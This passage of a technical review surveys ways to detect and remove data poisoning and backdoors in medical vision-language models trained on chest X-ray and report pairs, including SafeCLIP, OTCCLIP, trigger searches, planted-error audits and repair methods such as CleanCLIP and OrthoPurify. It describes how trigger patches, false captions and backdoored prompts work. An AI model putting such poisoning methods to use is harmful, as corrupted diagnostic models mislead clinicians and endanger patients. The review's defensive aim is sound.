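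Some statements are always or nearly always wrong, whatever the image shows. Examples are a report titled "left knee" that describes the right knee, a "left middle lobe" (the left lung normally has two lobes), or a prostate in a patient recorded as female. Rules that flag these statements are easy to apply and raise few false alarms, though the recorded sex may be the mistake and some patients have unusual anatomy. But the rules catch few errors, because most false findings could be true of the patient.

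### Checking the images

Resizing or compressing an image changes its pixel hash. A perceptual hash can still match the copies because it shrinks each image to a tiny grid and records which squares are brighter than their neighbours, so similar images have similar codes. Chest X-rays all look much alike at that size, so a threshold suited to everyday photographs may flag X-rays of different patients as duplicates. Comparing the flagged images again at full resolution can separate them.

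A program can find repeated local marks by cutting small areas out of the images, especially near the corners, and grouping those that look the same. Most groups will be side markers, stamps and black boxes, so the next step is to compare the reports on marked films with those on similar unmarked ones.

The file's header may also label a plainly frontal image as a side view, or list conversion software that the hospital wasn't using that month. Such conflicts usually come from careless data entry, but a cluster of them from one day or one workstation is a reason to inspect that batch.

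Frequency checks look for patterns too faint to see. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves of different widths and directions, so a regular pattern spread over the whole film appears as a peak at one frequency. The program compares each film's peaks with the usual ones for the same scanner and conversion software, because image compression and the grids that reduce scattered X-rays can also leave regular lines. Shrinking images, as was done for ReXGradient-160K, removes many fine patterns.

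Averaging can reveal a pattern that is invisible in a single film. If the pattern changes brightness by 1 level and random variation between films is 10 levels, averaging 75 films cuts the variation to about 1.2 levels, and averaging 400 cuts it to 0.5. But the program has to know which films to average. If the text check finds an odd phrase, the program could average the films paired with that phrase.

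### Why agreement scores depend on when the model is trained

Scores for how well an image and its text agree usually come from a contrastive model, and contrastive training raises the similarity of every pair in the corpus, whether correctly matched or not. A model trained on a poisoned pair may therefore score it as a good match.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) found in *Better Safe than Sorry* that when 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned, a single ordinary pass through the data was enough to make poisoned and clean pairs indistinguishable by score. Their defence, SafeCLIP, scores the pairs before the model can learn the false links.

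SafeCLIP first trains the image encoder and the text encoder separately for five passes. This stage doesn't compare images with captions, so the model can't learn false matches from it. In a medical corpus, the image encoder would group a pneumonia film with other pneumonia films, while the text encoder would group its false report, "clear lungs", with other normal reports. The model then trains for one pass with the ordinary contrastive loss, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This links large groups of images with large groups of captions and leaves most poisoned pairs with low similarity scores.

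SafeCLIP next fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores, a technique called a Gaussian mixture model. The probability that pair $i$, with score $s_i$, belongs to the higher curve is

$$p_i=\frac{\pi_H\,\mathcal N(s_i;\mu_H,\sigma_H^2)}{\pi_H\,\mathcal N(s_i;\mu_H,\sigma_H^2)+\pi_L\,\mathcal N(s_i;\mu_L,\sigma_L^2)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and width of each curve, $\pi$ is the share of pairs under it, and $H$ and $L$ stand for high and low. Pairs with a probability above 0.9 form the safe set, which the model uses to learn how images and text match. It keeps learning from the other images and captions, but separately. After each pass it scores everything again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the corpus.

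The result depends heavily on the number of slow passes. With one, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set. With none, 12.28% did, because the model had not yet linked images with text, and with two, 6.8% did.

The cut-off also matters. The table shows a test on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, about 500 of them poisoned, with the published percentages converted into numbers of pairs.

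| Cut-off | Pairs in the safe set | Poisoned pairs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 58,000 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 114,000 | Fewer than 1 on average |
| 0.7 | 290,000 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 452,000 | 28 |

These results are good for a training method but would make a poor list for manual review. At a cut-off of 0.9, a reviewer would have 886,000 suspect pairs to read. Even at 0.5 there would be 548,000, with fewer than one poisoned pair per thousand. SafeCLIP can tolerate so many false alarms because it never discards the suspect pairs.

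Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested SafeCLIP on four sets of everyday photographs, with 0.05% to 0.15% of the image-text pairs poisoned. On the two Conceptual Captions sets, models trained the ordinary way misclassified 15 of the 16 images targeted by the attack, while those trained with SafeCLIP misclassified none. Across all four sets, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from up to 100% to 5% or less. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same, and training took roughly 30% longer. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, SafeCLIP's scores no longer separated most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, though a small set of trusted pairs might help.

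### Giving the image a different caption

RoCLIP, a defence from 2023, breaks the link between a poisoned image and its caption by replacing the caption. It keeps a pool of captions from other pairs and, in some training passes, matches each image with the most similar caption in the pool. A pneumonia X-ray with a false normal report would ideally get another patient's pneumonia report. This could be a serious problem in medicine, because that report may be wrong about the side or size of a finding or the presence of a pacemaker, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

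Zhang, Gao and colleagues argued that one score for a whole image and a whole caption overlooks small inconsistencies. Their method, OTCCLIP, also draws on a pool but compares parts of the image with individual words. It uses optimal transport, a way to find the cheapest way of moving one set of things onto another. If $S_{uv}$ is the similarity between image patch $u$ and word $v$, and $T_{uv}$ is how much of the patch's weight goes to that word, the mismatch is

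$$M=\min_T\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-S_{uv})$$

All of each patch's weight has to go somewhere, and each word has to receive its full share. (The actual method adds a term that speeds up the calculation.)

Suppose a film has two patches, one showing fluid at the lung base and the other a normal heart, and its report reads "effusion, heart". Each patch and each word carries half the weight. The correct matches have distances of 0.1 and 0.2, and the wrong ones have distances of 0.8 and 0.7. The plan with the lowest average distance uses the correct matches and averages 0.15. If someone replaces "effusion" with "clear", and its distance from the lung base becomes 0.9 while the other distances stay the same, the lowest average rises to 0.55.

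The mismatch is obvious here because half the report changed. In a report of 32 equally weighted words, raising one word's mismatch score from 0.1 to 0.9 would add at most 0.025 to the total. Comparing image parts with words should help detect a report about the wrong patient, but a single deleted "no" could still be very hard to detect.

The OTCCLIP paper reports that its method did better than the earlier defences in its tests. The comparison also shows how much the results depend on who runs the test. The percentages below are success rates for targeted poisoning on the same million-pair subset.

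| Test by | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman | 93.75% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |

Different poisoning rates may explain part of the gap. Zhang, Gao and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for targeted attacks on every dataset, but 0.5% later in the same passage. If the higher figure is right, their test exposed RoCLIP to ten times as many poisoned pairs. On the COCO photographs, 6.25% of targeted attacks still succeeded against OTCCLIP.

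The two teams also report different side effects for RoCLIP. In the SafeCLIP study, it lowered accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points when the model classified images by comparing them with phrases. In the OTCCLIP study, which used a smaller training set, it lowered accuracy by about one point. OTCCLIP slightly improved average accuracy but needs more computing time, which could limit its use on very large corpora.

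RoCLIP and OTCCLIP reduce the harm from false captions but do not identify which captions are false. A corpus owner could perhaps list the pairs whose original text matches the image much worse than the best text in the pool does. That would be a new use of these methods and would need its own test.

### Adding outside knowledge

An agreement check can also test whether the image contains what the text implies. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) uses a language model to list visible features for each caption or type of object, such as paws and fur for a dog. It then keeps the five features that best fit the image and trains the vision-language model to link them with image patches.

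It then uses these links to limit the influence of suspect data. Patches that fit none of the features get less attention, which makes it harder for the model to rely on a small trigger. A pair with poor overall agreement also gets a smaller weight $\lambda_i$ in the loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1{2N}\sum_{i}\lambda_i\,\mathcal L_i$$

Here $\mathcal L_i$ stands for the contrastive terms of one pair. A pair with weight 0.2 pulls its image and text together a quarter as strongly as a pair with weight 0.8.

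The tests used COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of everyday photographs. With 0.01% of the COCO training data poisoned, a visible patch made the undefended model retrieve the attacker's type of caption first 90.7% of the time. Semantic Shield cut this to 0.9%. Another test used no trigger and paired photographs of dogs with captions about boats at a rate of 0.24%. The defence reduced the share of false matches in the first ten results from 82% to 2.5%. It also made retrieval modestly less accurate in some Flickr30k tests. In the one with two kinds of mismatch, the share of searches that found the right caption in the first ten results fell from 68.1% to 62.1%.

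Ishmam and Thomas expect the method to work less well on charts and abstract text, which would affect any corpus of journal figures. They also warn that an attacker might target the language model through the caption. Radiology is also difficult because a model can list the visible features of a collapsed lung, but a report such as "no acute abnormality" mostly describes what is absent.

### Searching for pairs with unusual neighbours

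The defences above change how a model trains. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents the most relevant method for producing a list of suspect pairs. Huang and colleagues train a model on the suspect corpus as it stands and look at where each example lies among the others. They found that backdoor examples had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones.

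Older statistical tools for finding outliers can measure this. Let $d_k(x)$ be the distance from example $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(x)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours. One common score is

$$\text{outlier score}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

An example in an evenly filled region scores about 1. An example whose $k$-th neighbour is 0.6 away scores 3 if the same distance is 0.2 for each of its neighbours. Because the score compares an example with its neighbours, rare types of image need not score high when their whole region is sparse.

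Poisoned pairs could also look ordinary because they are one another's neighbours. Searching for neighbours in a small random subset reduces this risk. If 75 of a million pairs are poisoned, a subset of 2,000 contains an average of 0.15 poisoned pairs.

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, usually with 0.01% to 0.1% poisoned. Once a trained model was available, the detector could process the whole set in about 15 minutes on four GPUs. It also flagged accidental mismatches and uncovered an unintentional backdoor that a popular open-source model had already learned. This supports Jin and colleagues' warning that ordinary data can contain unplanned triggers.

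The method was weaker when the model's image encoder was a vision transformer, a design now in wide use, and when the text of the poisoned pairs matched their images. One experiment removed the most suspicious 10% of the data, or 300,000 of 3 million pairs. A hospital group could hardly accept that loss, especially if it included pairs showing its rarest diseases. Huang and colleagues also retested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP and found that targeted poisoning still succeeded against both.

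Text attacks can also get past existing defenses. Yao and colleagues used false captions to defeat RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and the post-training repair method CleanCLIP.

### What little medical testing shows

Researchers have developed and tested all of these defences on everyday photographs. X-rays are harder to screen because they look so alike that a model places them near each other whatever the diagnosis. "Sparse" and "dissimilar" may therefore mean something different in a medical corpus.

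The closest medical test used databases that a model consults, rather than training data. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tried three filters on databases of chest X-rays or tissue slides. One removed dense or isolated groups of images, another did the same for texts, and the third removed pairs with low image-text similarity. The poisoned entries were retrieved about as often with each filter as without it.

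The test measured retrieval, not the share of false entries removed, so it doesn't give the sensitivity of the filters. But it is the most direct medical evidence available, and it is discouraging. It would be unwise to declare a medical corpus clean just because a simple similarity filter found nothing.

### When the scoring model learned from the same source

A scoring model can be contaminated even if the corpus owner never trained it. Many medical models are trained on MIMIC-CXR or on figures from open-access journals, and many new corpora draw on the same sources. A model trained on reports that omit enlarged hearts may give a high score to a film of an enlarged heart paired with a report that doesn't mention it. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman point out that filtering by similarity needs a clean model. The right threshold also varies with the type of attack.

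One precaution is to divide the corpus into five parts, train the scoring model on four and score the fifth, then repeat until every part has been scored. The model can't have memorised the exact pairs it scores. This helps if all the false pairs about one patient are in the same part, but it does little against a backdoor spread across the corpus, since each training set would still contain about 200 of 250 poisoned pairs.

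Dividing the corpus by hospital is better when one partner is the likely source of the false pairs. A model trained only on the other hospitals' data hasn't learned from that partner's false pairs. It also hasn't learned the partner's style, so the threshold has to come from that hospital's own scores. A model trained before a batch of reports existed is useful too, because it can't have learned from that batch.

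The approach of Huang and colleagues has a different weakness, which is that it relies on the traces poisoning leaves in a model trained on the suspect data. Running it alongside a score from an independent model makes sense, because each may detect corruption that the other misses.

### Language models and radiologists as readers

A similarity score gives little indication of why a pair was flagged, whereas a language model can identify the sentence that may be wrong. In a 2024 test on text alone, Gertz and colleagues inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 radiology reports. GPT-4, now several generations old, came close to radiologists at detecting them, according to *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026). These errors were in the wording, so a reader could find them without seeing the image.

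Newer work also checks the image. CorBenchX (2025) is a set of test reports with five types of inserted error, used to measure how well vision-language models find them. *RADAR* (2026) extends report review to three-dimensional scans. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* gives a language model evidence taken from the image and varies only the method of comparing it with the report. This design is useful because it separates errors in reading the film from errors in judging whether film and text agree.

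In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) built a more specialised checker for individual findings. They changed findings and their locations in genuine reports to create a large set of true and false statements about each image, then trained a model to tell them apart. When they used it on reports written by other AI models, its results closely matched those of a check against the true reports, with a concordance correlation of 0.997 (1 is perfect agreement).

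This comes closest to what a corpus check needs, since it can test "effusion, left" separately from the rest of the report. However, the figure measures agreement in the scores given to AI-written reports, not the share of false sentences that the checker would catch in a hospital's archive. Errors made by a program may also be easier to recognise than a careful human edit.

A vision-language model may also answer from the text and ignore the image. A quick test is to give it the same reports with other patients' images. If its verdicts hardly change, it isn't checking whether the text and image agree.

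Half of the 200 reports in the GPT-4 test contained errors, which makes a detector look precise. A check that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct reports would flag 91 of the 200, and 90 of those would contain errors. The same check would be much less precise on a large corpus with only a few hundred poisoned pairs.

### What 10,200 flags contain

Suppose a million pairs include 250 corrupted ones, and the same check runs on all of them. If $s$ is its sensitivity and $f$ the share of sound pairs that it flags, the share of flags that are truly corrupted is

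$$\frac{sK}{sK+f(N-K)}=\frac{0.9\times250}{0.9\times250+0.01\times999{,}750}=\frac{225}{10{,}222}\approx2.2\%$$

The check flags about 10,200 pairs, and roughly 98 of every 100 are false alarms. Reading them at the pace of the 3D-RAD reviewers would take about 200 to 270 hours. Deleting them automatically would remove nearly 10,000 sound pairs, possibly concentrated in a few groups of patients.

A random sample of 10,200 pairs would instead have a 92% chance of including at least one corrupted pair, but would contain only two or three on average. The flagged pairs contain nearly 90 times as many if the check works as well on this corruption as it did in testing. The table shows what happens if it doesn't.

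| How the check handles the corruption | Corrupted pairs among 10,200 flagged | Corrupted pairs among 10,200 random |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of it | 225 | 2 or 3 |
| Treats it like any sound pair | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Scores it as an excellent match | 0 | 2 or 3 |

A contaminated scoring model could produce the last row. A random sample is therefore still necessary, because the chance of drawing a corrupted pair doesn't depend on how any model scores it.

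The random sample can't replace the check either. If the check works, 25 corrupted pairs remain among the unflagged ones, and a random sample of 11,900 from those has only a 26% chance of including any. If the check has missed all 250, the same sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. A clearly false report among the unflagged pairs may therefore mean that the check is failing, as well as that the pair is corrupted.

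Running several checks can greatly increase the number of pairs to review. Ten independent checks that each flag 1% of sound pairs would together flag about 9.6% of them, or roughly 96,000 in a million. Requiring two checks to agree reduces these false flags. If both catch 90% of the corruption and their errors are independent, they would both flag about 100 sound pairs and 202 corrupted ones, so two thirds of the flags would be right. Real checks are rarely independent, because a short or translated report can trigger several of them at once. Agreement between a frequency check and a text check is more convincing than agreement between two similarity scores from related models.

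Ordinary mistakes also add to the queue. If 4.6% of the pairs had errors like those in the Kunming reports and the check caught 90% of them, it would flag about 51,000 pairs instead of 10,200. Most would be worth correcting, but they would make the 225 poisoned pairs harder to find. Sorting the flags by hospital, date, diagnosis and direction of error would let readers start with groups of errors in the same direction.

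## Testing the check, testing the model and acting on a finding

A team can measure how many corrupted pairs its reviewers and programs miss by planting known errors among the pairs under review and counting how many the reviewers flag. Sorting the flags doesn't show this, because it only decides what reviewers read first.

### Planting known errors

Someone outside the review team should make the planted pairs, working from copies of pairs a radiologist has already confirmed. Each kind of corruption needs its own set: altered images, altered reports, reports from another patient, and groups of films that share a mark and a conclusion. The planted pairs should come from every hospital and enter the queue in random order, and the reviewers shouldn't know how many to expect.

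The copies also have to go through the same de-identification and file conversion as everything else. Otherwise a program may catch a planted film only because someone saved it twice. Including some re-saved copies that contain no planted error shows whether this is happening and gives the rate of false alarms.

A mark is suspicious only when it repeats across many films, so a group of 75 films that share the same dot provides one test of the check. If the check finds 8 of 10 such groups, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 49% to 94%.

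Separate sets matter because a check can do well on one kind of corruption and fail on another. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 poisoned pairs into Conceptual Captions and ran a detection method called Anti-Backdoor Learning. When the captions were false, it found 65% of the pairs with a visible patch and 54% of those with a faint pattern over the whole image. When the images had a patch but the captions were true, it found 3 of the 1,500.

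### What 85 and 40 out of 100 mean

Suppose reviewers receive 100 planted image errors and 100 planted text errors, and catch 85 and 40 of them. If $\hat s$ is the share caught and $m$ the number planted, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity:

$$\frac{\hat s+\dfrac{z^2}{2m}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{m}+\dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{m}},\qquad z=1.96$$

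The table applies the results to the earlier example of a million pairs and a random sample of 11,900. Figures in brackets use the low end of the interval, which is safer for planning.

| | Image errors | Text errors |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 85 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| 95% interval for sensitivity | 77% to 91% | 31% to 50% |
| Chance of catching at least one of 250 corrupted pairs | 92% (90%) | 70% (60%) |
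| Most corrupted pairs that a clean sample leaves plausible | 300 (330) | 630 (815) |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance of catching one of 250 | 14,000 (15,500) | 29,800 (38,500) |

If these reviewers find nothing wrong, they can reasonably conclude that the corpus has fewer than about 330 altered images, but they can't rule out 800 altered reports. Averaging the two results would give a sensitivity of 62.5% and a limit of about 400 for both images and reports, which is far too low for reports.

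These figures are for people reading a random sample. If a program first chooses which pairs they read, the errors it misses also lower the detection rate. For example, if the program flags 60% of the text errors and reviewers recognise 40% of those, together they catch only 24%.

Estimating sensitivity for every hospital takes many more planted pairs. With 50 hospitals and 100 pairs for each of three kinds of error, the team would plant 15,000 pairs, more than the whole random sample. Planting ten per hospital is feasible but gives imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 4 of 10, for example, the interval runs from 17% to 69%. A workable compromise is to plant 100 pairs for each kind of error in each group of hospitals that share a language, reporting system and type of examination, including a few from every hospital. If reviewers catch none of ten pairs from one hospital, their sensitivity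 there is probably below 30%, whatever the group average.

### Why real poisoning may be harder to catch

People who design a check tend to test it with the kind of errors it looks for. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) poisoned a model using a coloured patch, then added the same patch to 500 or 1,000 everyday photographs. Their program, which looks for a distinct region that the model misreads, identified 87% to 90% of them. An adversary could instead choose a faint mark, or a borderline film with a false report that a radiologist might defend. Reviewers may also be more alert than usual when one pair in 60 contains a planted error.

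Testing with planted pairs can also overstate how well pair agreement scores detect real poisoned pairs if the scoring model was trained on the corpus. The model may score the real poisoned pairs highly because it has already seen them, while the planted pairs are new to it and score low. To avoid this, the team can train a separate scoring model on a copy of the corpus that includes the planted pairs, and delete that model afterwards.

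Planted errors can be less predictable if a radiologist from another hospital writes them, or if they are real mistakes taken from the first versions of reports that a doctor later corrected. Even then, the measured sensitivity is best treated as an upper limit. If an adversary's text edits were half as easy to catch as the planted errors, the corpus could still contain about 1,260 of them after a clean sample of 11,900.

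### Keeping planted pairs out of training

Planted pairs should appear only in the review queue and that disposable copy. A register should list the hashes of each planted image and its text, and the training program should reject any pair that matches on both. Matching on the image alone would also reject genuine pairs, because a planted text error uses an unaltered image.

Any language model that writes captions or questions should work from the corpus, never from the queue, because it could otherwise turn one planted error into several new pairs that the register doesn't list. Before training starts, someone should also confirm that any change in the number of pairs is fully explained by the pairs reviewers deliberately added or removed.

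### Testing the trained model

Accuracy on an ordinary test set misses a backdoor because the films rarely carry the trigger. If 2 of 2,000 test films carry it, the backdoor can change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the prompt attack by Hanif and colleagues, BiomedCLIP with a backdoored prompt classified 84.1% of ordinary COVID-19 test films correctly, compared with 84.3% for a clean prompt in the earlier study. With the backdoored prompt, it gave the attacker's answer on almost every film that carried the trigger.

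In one of the other tests, MedCLIP's accuracy on MIMIC-CXR did fall, from 58.5% to 47.2%. But a hospital that receives only the backdoored version has no score from a clean version to compare it with.

A team that trains its own model can make that comparison by training a second model without one hospital's data. The team then runs both models on the same films and reviews those where they disagree. Some disagreement is normal, because the second model was trained on less data about that hospital's patients and because training is partly random. Training the full model two or three times shows how much disagreement comes from chance. If the full model misses 60 pneumonias that the second model detects, and the second model misses only 5 that the full model detects, the omitted data deserve a closer look.

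This comparison can still mislead. If the test films lack the trigger, both models may give the same output for every film. Leaving out a hospital whose data is clean could also weaken a backdoor, since Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen one by providing contrast. The comparison can therefore suggest where to look, but someone still has to find the false pairs.

Testing by hospital and patient group is cheaper because it needs no extra training. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates in two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ films, and $\bar e$ the error rate in both together. A standard score for the difference is

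$$z=\frac{e_1-e_2}{\sqrt{\bar e(1-\bar e)\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)}}$$

Suppose a model misses 30 of 200 pneumonias on films with a certain stamp and 80 of 1,000 on films without it. The score is 3.1, which would be strong evidence if the team had planned only this comparison. If the team had instead searched 288 groups, chance alone would produce about one score that large in every two such searches.

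*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. In one exploratory analysis, researchers compared a clean image classifier's errors inside and outside time windows that began on each hour and lasted 1 to 12 hours. For images of military facilities, the window from 8:00 to 9:00 gave a score of −14.3, far too large to be explained by the number of windows tested. The classifier had no backdoor, so a large difference between groups doesn't prove an attack. The same method could compare a medical model's errors on portable and fixed X-rays, or on night and day reports.

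The team can test whether a mark itself changes the model's answer by adding it to films that lack it and covering it on films that have it. The team should also try a harmless mark of the same size in the same place, because any change to a film can affect the model's answer. If a hospital's stamp turns 60 of 200 correct pneumonia readings into "normal" and a plain grey rectangle turns 4, the model has learned something about the stamp. It may have learned this from correct pairs, though, if the stamp comes from a clinic where few patients have pneumonia. For models that take text as input, the test should include any unusual phrase that came with the marked films.

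### Searching a model for an unknown trigger

Adding marks works only for marks that someone has thought of. Another approach is to search the model's parameters for an input that behaves like a trigger. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed AMDET, which does this for the text half of models like CLIP. They found that a trigger word makes the model's representations of all the words in a sentence very similar. AMDET searches for an artificial word, represented as a list of numbers, that has this effect. The artificial word must also change the sentence's overall representation and make the model differ from a trusted one.

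OpenAI's original CLIP also contained such artificial words, although nobody had planted them. AMDET tries to exclude these cases by measuring how the quantity its search minimises changes when the numbers are altered slightly. This quantity forms a smooth bowl around a planted trigger but an irregular shape around a natural one.

In a test on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET detected 89% of the backdoored ones, and 92% of the models it flagged were backdoored. Its F1 score was 89.9%. One scan took about five and a half minutes on a single graphics card.

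Half of the models used to test AMDET had backdoors, which makes its flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. The results imply that AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of clean CLIP models. If one downloaded CLIP model in 100 had a backdoor, about 14 of every 15 flags would be false alarms. It therefore makes sense to run more tests on a flagged model before discarding it.

AMDET needs full access to the model's parameters and an earlier version of the model that the user trusts. A trusted version is hard to provide if the earlier model was trained on the same hospital archive. AMDET also assumes a fixed trigger phrase that works on any input. It doesn't search for marks on images or for targeted poisoning of one patient's film, and its tests included no medical models.

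*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) checks models with a learned prompt for image triggers by reconstructing a possible trigger for each answer the model can give. TrojAI's researchers had their best results with trigger reconstruction, but Reese and colleagues warn that a detector built for one type of AI often works poorly on another.

### The first steps after a finding

Before anyone corrects a suspicious pair, the team should save the pair, its source records, the corpus version with its hashes, the access logs, and a copy of every model trained on the pair. Access to this evidence should be restricted, because anyone who tampered with the pair may still have an account. Someone should also check the hospital's original record immediately, since a false report there could affect the patient's treatment.

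The next step is to trace the error to its source. *BEAGLE* (2023) recommends treating a backdoor like a computer break-in, by finding the root cause, assessing the damage and then building a scanner for similar attacks. In a corpus, the root cause might be a conversion script, a translator or one person's account. The scanner could be a search for every pair with the same mark, phrase or direction of error.

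Investigators can also trace a model's bad output back to the poisoned training examples behind it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) tested this on models that complete computer code. Its method, CodeTracer, missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples, and in one case it wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean ones. At that rate, a search of a million pairs would produce about 500 false flags, which reviewers could read in a couple of days. It is unknown whether CodeTracer would work as well on images and reports.

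Finding one altered report gives only a rough idea of how many there are. Suppose reviewers who catch 40% of altered reports find one in a sample of 238 from a hospital with 20,000 pairs. The hospital could plausibly have from about 5 to 1,200 altered reports. If the altered report came through a script that processed 1,500 pairs in March, reviewers should read all 1,500, which would take 30 to 40 hours at the pace of the *3D-RAD* reviewers. They should then draw a new random sample from the hospital's other 18,500 pairs.

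Reading the whole batch also helps to tell an accident from an attack, though none of these clues is conclusive.

| Clue | More typical of an accident | More typical of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the errors | Varied, or explained by one faulty rule | Always the same false finding, with no rule that explains it |
| Timing | Begins with a software change | Begins with one person's access |
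| Extent | Every record that the faulty step handled | Selected records among many that the same person handled |
| Marks or phrases | Found equally on correct and false pairs | Found almost only on false pairs |

If the cause remains unclear, the team should assume the corruption was deliberate when deciding what else to check, and so review the same account's other contributions, including those to other hospitals' data.

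Meanwhile, the affected batch and any captions, questions or image panels made from it should stay in quarantine, kept on file but not used for training. Hospitals that use a model trained on the batch need to know about the finding, and can return to an earlier version if one exists.

### Retraining after removing the pairs

Retraining without the quarantined data is the most direct remedy, but it works only if the team has found nearly all of the poison. In one experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million produced a 95% attack success rate, and 1,500 produced 99.9%. A team that removed 1,425 of those 1,500 pairs could therefore retrain at great expense and still have a backdoor that works almost as often. It is safer to remove the whole suspect batch than only the pairs that reviewers recognised, and to repeat the test with added marks on the new model.

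If the corrupted pairs entered during fine-tuning, the team can go back to the model saved before that stage, which takes much less work than training from scratch.

### Repairing a contrastive model

Repair tries to remove a backdoor from a finished model, usually by training it further on clean data. CleanCLIP was an early method for contrastive models. After poisoning a model with 1,500 pairs, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs with the loss

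$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{pairs}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{separate}}$$

The first term is the ordinary contrastive loss. The second compares each image with a distorted copy of itself and each caption with a reworded copy, so the model relearns images and text separately. The two $\lambda$ values weight the terms. Using both terms worked best. The ordinary loss alone left attack success at 99.8%, while the second term alone cut it to 0.9% but lowered clean accuracy from about 19% to 13%.

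The method needs a lot of clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the visible-patch attack still succeeded 53% of the time. Few hospitals have even 10,000 pairs that a radiologist has checked.

EftCLIP, a November 2025 method from Hossain and colleagues, chooses the clean data more carefully. It uses a separate object detector to check whether the objects the model identifies are in the photograph. Fine-tuning then concentrates on the labels that the backdoor seems to affect. The improvement over CleanCLIP was modest, and a medical version would need a detector that can reliably locate pneumonia.

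Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, showed that these results depend heavily on the trigger. CleanCLIP did much worse when they replaced the usual patch of random noise with coloured stripes or a word printed across the image. This may be because CleanCLIP's distortions resemble noise more than stripes or lettering. Their own method, PAR, pushes the model's representations away from their poisoned state while training on clean pairs. It did better, but the backdoor still worked on many images.

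| Repair and starting model | Trigger | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP, small model | Patch | 99.94%, 10.46% | 19.06%, 18.10% |
| EftCLIP, small model | Patch | 99.94%, 9.70% | 19.04%, 19.42% |
| CleanCLIP, OpenAI's CLIP | Patch | 94.6%, 17% | 58.4%, 57% |
| EftCLIP, OpenAI's CLIP | Patch | 94.60%, 13.87% | 58.40%, 58.20% |
| CleanCLIP, OpenAI's CLIP | Striped patch | 99.8%, 62.3% | 57.6%, 53.0% |
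| PAR, OpenAI's CLIP | Striped patch | 99.8%, 42.4% | 57.6%, 53.0% |
| CleanCLIP, OpenAI's CLIP | Printed word | 95.6%, 42.4% | 56.9%, 53.3% |
| PAR, OpenAI's CLIP | Printed word | 95.6%, 18.1% | 56.9%, 53.4% |

The small model was trained on 3 million pairs and OpenAI's on 400 million, which explains the gap in clean accuracy. Printed words are the most worrying trigger for radiology, because many films already have letters and stamps on them.

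Computer-generated training data may help where clean data are scarce. In another test of PAR, on a different version of CLIP, 500,000 computer-generated pairs cut the striped patch's success rate from 99.1% to 3.7%. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 59.8% to 48.0%, which is a large loss for a diagnostic model.

### Repairing a model that writes text

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors from models that write text. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with photograph captioning. After fine-tuning, five of six backdoors still worked more than 83% of the time.

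Their own method, OrthoPurify, compares the suspect model with the original from before fine-tuning. They briefly train the original on 64 clean examples to learn which way ordinary fine-tuning moves its parameters. They then look for directions in which only the suspect model moved, and undo those:

$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}$$

Here $W$ is a table of the suspect model's parameters, $\Delta W$ is the change fine-tuning made to them, and $D$ holds the suspect directions. If fine-tuning changed two parameters by 3 and 4, and only the second parameter's direction is suspect, the repair keeps the 3 and undoes the 4.

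Attack success fell to 0% in all the main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reported near-zero attack success rates after resetting the most sensitive parts of the layer that links images to text.

Both methods need the original parameters, so they suit poisoning during fine-tuning but can't help if the original model learned the backdoor from a poisoned corpus. The backdoor that OrthoPurify removed made the models write an obvious taunt about hacking. A backdoor that makes a model write "no effusion" might be harder to remove, because the model must still be able to write that phrase in correct reports.

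### What is known about repairing medical models

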